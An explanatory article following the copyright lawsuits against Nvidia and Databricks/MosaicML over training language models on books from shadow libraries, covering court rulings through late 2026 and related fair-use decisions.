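### More libraries and more models

By the time Nazemian tried to leave, there were five plaintiffs. The novelist Andre Dubus III and the journalist Susan Orlean had brought a very similar suit against Nvidia, and on 29 May 2024 the court declared the two cases related. According to the *Joint Case Management Statement* of December 2024, Nvidia wanted to combine the cases quickly, and the lawyers were discussing it. By October 2025 the authors' side had drafted a single complaint for both.

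The original complaints were about The Pile, the training dataset that included Books3. The authors' lawyers suspected that Nvidia had used other pirate libraries too, and in July 2024 they asked for its documents on Library Genesis (LibGen), Z-Library, Sci-Hub and Anna's Archive. Nvidia refused. The court sided with Nvidia because the authors had alleged only that the company used The Pile, and on 25 September 2025 the court rejected their challenge to that decision. The next day, according to the October motion, Nvidia produced documents that led to a new allegation that it had downloaded millions of books from other shadow libraries. Most of the details are blacked out in the public version of the motion.

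The motion also makes an argument that is easier to check, based on figures Nvidia published for a later model, Nemotron-4 15B. Nvidia trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. English text made up 70% of them, and books made up 4.6% of the English, or about 258 billion tokens. At roughly four characters to a token, all of Books3 would supply only about 27 billion, so Nvidia must have used many more books or gone through the same ones repeatedly. The lawyers concluded that it had probably turned to the big shadow libraries, but the arithmetic can't show where the books came from. Some could have been licensed or out of copyright.

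In January 2026 Tigar allowed the new complaint. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bad news for NVIDIA* says the authors could add more Nvidia models, downloads from Anna's Archive and other shadow libraries, and claims that Nvidia was responsible for infringement by its customers. They filed the complaint on 16 January. LexisNexis reported that it alleged dealings between Nvidia and Anna's Archive, which searches legal and illegal libraries and offers donors faster downloads. Nvidia had allegedly asked about "high-speed access" to the collection, according to TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA's Shadow Library Scripts 'Have No Other Purpose' Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026).

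Nvidia asked Tigar to dismiss much of this complaint and to pause discovery on the disputed parts while he decided. ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted that Tigar refused to block the authors' written requests before ruling. In March Nvidia withdrew its request to dismiss the claims about Anna's Archive and several other libraries, so those went ahead without a ruling.

Sallie Kim, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, ordered Nvidia in April to produce basic information within a month. Law360's *Nazemian et al v. NVIDIA Corporation* reported that she told the company "it isn't that complicated" and said its months of delay left her "astonished" and "puzzled".

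### The ruling of 5 May 2026

Tigar ruled on Nvidia's motion on 5 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims*, 2026). He kept the claims of direct and contributory infringement and dismissed the claim of vicarious infringement, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again on that claim. He did not find that Nvidia had infringed anyone's copyright. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim.

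On direct infringement, Nvidia's best argument concerned Megatron 345M, one of the models the authors had added. *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that Nvidia said it had trained this model on parts of The Pile other than Books3, which would mean the authors' books were not used to train it. But Nvidia relied on information from a website, and Tigar declined to treat it as established fact just because it was publicly available. If Nvidia later proves this with better evidence, the authors will probably lose their claim over that model, though the case covers four others.

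The claims about customers were harder, because the Supreme Court had just changed the law. Nvidia sells a toolkit for building language models, the NeMo Megatron Framework. The authors alleged that the toolkit came with scripts (short programs) that let customers automatically download The Pile and prepare it for training. They argued that this made Nvidia liable for contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe.

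Earlier in 2026 the Supreme Court had narrowed that kind of liability in *Cox v. Sony*, in which music companies had sued an internet provider over its subscribers' piracy. Nvidia's *Supplemental Brief Addressing Cox Communications* (2026) quotes the new test, under which a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Merely knowing that customers will infringe isn't enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use.

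Nvidia argued that the authors could show neither. Customers can use the framework with any data, including licensed text, and for tasks such as speech recognition. Nvidia had never promoted it as a tool for piracy. Customers had to switch on the download option themselves, and the authors hadn't identified anyone who had done so.

Tigar considered the scripts separately from the framework. He wrote that, as the authors described them, the scripts had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement". That made them different from Cox's internet service, and from the video recorders in an older case that Sony won because people could also use the machines lawfully. He also found that writing and distributing the code could count as inducement, because advertising is just one example of how a company might encourage infringement. TorrentFreak thought this was the first AI training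 case to apply the *Cox* test.

The result depends largely on what counts as the "service", because almost any large toolkit has lawful uses, but a single script inside it may have only one use. Tigar's approach seems right to the extent that a company shouldn't be able to protect an infringing tool by bundling it with lawful ones. But the authors still have to prove what they alleged, a qualification missing from TorrentFreak's headline. Anyone may copy some of the material in The Pile, so Nvidia can argue that even the scripts have a lawful use. The authors will also need evidence that at least one customer used the scripts to copy their books, because Nvidia can't have contributed to infringement if none occurred.

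The vicarious claim failed on both requirements, control and profit. The authors had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from getting or using the books. They also gave no facts suggesting that The Pile drew customers to Nvidia. Tigar gave them 21 days to fix these problems. Their next complaint appears to be the one they filed in November. TorrentFreak describes it as resting on direct and contributory infringement, so they have probably dropped the vicarious claim.

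### The distribution claims and the schedule

On 23 November 2026 Tigar allowed the authors to accuse Nvidia of distributing pirated books as well as copying them. They filed the new complaint the next day. Faisal reported that it draws on internal documents Nvidia produced between April and July.

The authors allege that Nvidia downloaded books from Anna's Archive, LibGen and other shadow libraries with tools that can use BitTorrent. People on a BitTorrent network download pieces of a file from one another, and a downloader's software may upload pieces to others at the same time. Both sides agree that whether it uploads depends on the settings. The authors' lawyers say the code Nvidia gave them in June shows that the company took some steps to limit uploading but never turned it off.

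They also allege that Nvidia shared pirated books with business partners. The main one is Adobe. It allegedly worked with Nvidia to extract text from 250 million pages of PDFs, some of them from shadow libraries, and agreed to use Nvidia's language models in some of its products. The others are the AI companies Cohere and Imbue.

The evidence about the plaintiffs' own books is weaker. The plaintiffs state outright that Nvidia downloaded their books. But Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026), quoting a TorrentFreak report, says they allege only "on information and belief" that Nvidia uploaded those books or passed them to the three companies.

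These claims could still be valuable to the authors. Nvidia can argue that copying a novel to train a model is fair use, but uploading the novel to strangers doesn't train a model, so it is harder to defend that way.

The two sides also disagree about how recent the evidence can be. They had agreed on a cutoff of 1 July 2024, and Kim ruled that Nvidia didn't have to disclose datasets it downloaded later. The authors appealed to Tigar. Then, on 30 September 2026, Nvidia's lawyers told them about a further download after the cutoff, from a source that was already part of the case. According to PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026), Nvidia argued that this wouldn't increase statutory damages, because the law allows one award per work however often someone copies it. But the download could still increase the size of each award, because a company that went on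 downloading pirated books after authors had sued it would find it harder to deny wilful infringement, which carries a much higher maximum. Tigar had not ruled on the dispute when Nvidia made this argument on 5 October.

Tigar's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in March, set the class certification hearing for 26 August 2027. He will rule on certification before he schedules trial or summary judgment, in which a judge decides an issue without a trial because the important facts aren't in dispute.

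That is a setback for Nvidia. In September 2024, Tigar's *Order re Summary Judgment Briefing Schedule* had granted its request to let the parties argue fair use before class certification. An early win would probably have ended the case while Nvidia faced only a handful of authors. *Judge Tigar amends scheduling order in Nazemian v. NVIDIA* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) gave 4 December 2026 as the deadline for the last written arguments on summary judgment.

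### The Databricks case and fair use

The case against Databricks and MosaicML is much further along, and the claims against Databricks have become stronger. At first the authors accused Databricks only of vicarious infringement, over models MosaicML had made. They later added a claim of direct infringement over DBRX, Databricks' own series of models. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the first version of that claim, but his *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026) allowed a revised one on 21 April 2026.

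The authors allege that Databricks copied their books while developing DBRX, not that the books were in the model's final training data. Databricks replied that this copying was too remote from the finished product. Breyer found that the authors had tied the copying to DBRX closely enough for now. He will decide the question of remoteness once he has the evidence, and he noted that Databricks might still win on it. Developers often test data that they don't use in a final model, so the answer could matter to other companies too.

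Both sides have since asked for summary judgment on infringement and fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Breyer moved the hearing from 30 October to 18 December 2026, when it will be held by Zoom. By the blog's count, only three other AI copyright suits had reached this stage, excluding one already on appeal.

Nazemian may still be a plaintiff in this case. The parties listed him as one in 2025, and he tried to withdraw only from the Nvidia case. But Breyer's April order refers to the plaintiffs simply as authors, so it doesn't show whether he is still among them.

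Two other judges in Breyer's district have ruled on fair use, though neither ruling binds him. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* compares them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* describes a dispute with authors who opted out. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, on 25 June, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training to be fair use, but he treated the downloading and the training as a single use. He thought AI models could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, and said Meta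 won largely because the plaintiffs had offered so little evidence of this harm. He left open their claim that Meta had distributed books while torrenting. In March 2026 he let them add a related claim of contributory infringement, according to MLex's *US judge lets contributory infringement claim into authors' copyright suit* (2026).

The writers suing Databricks seem to be responding to Chhabria's point about evidence. Their lawyers have filed a notice about a disputed research paper on market "dilution", the term for this kind of harm from competing works. If Breyer follows Chhabria, the outcome may depend on whether he finds such evidence convincing. Under Alsup's approach, it would matter more where the books came from and whether the companies kept them. The writers say MosaicML's copies came from Books3.
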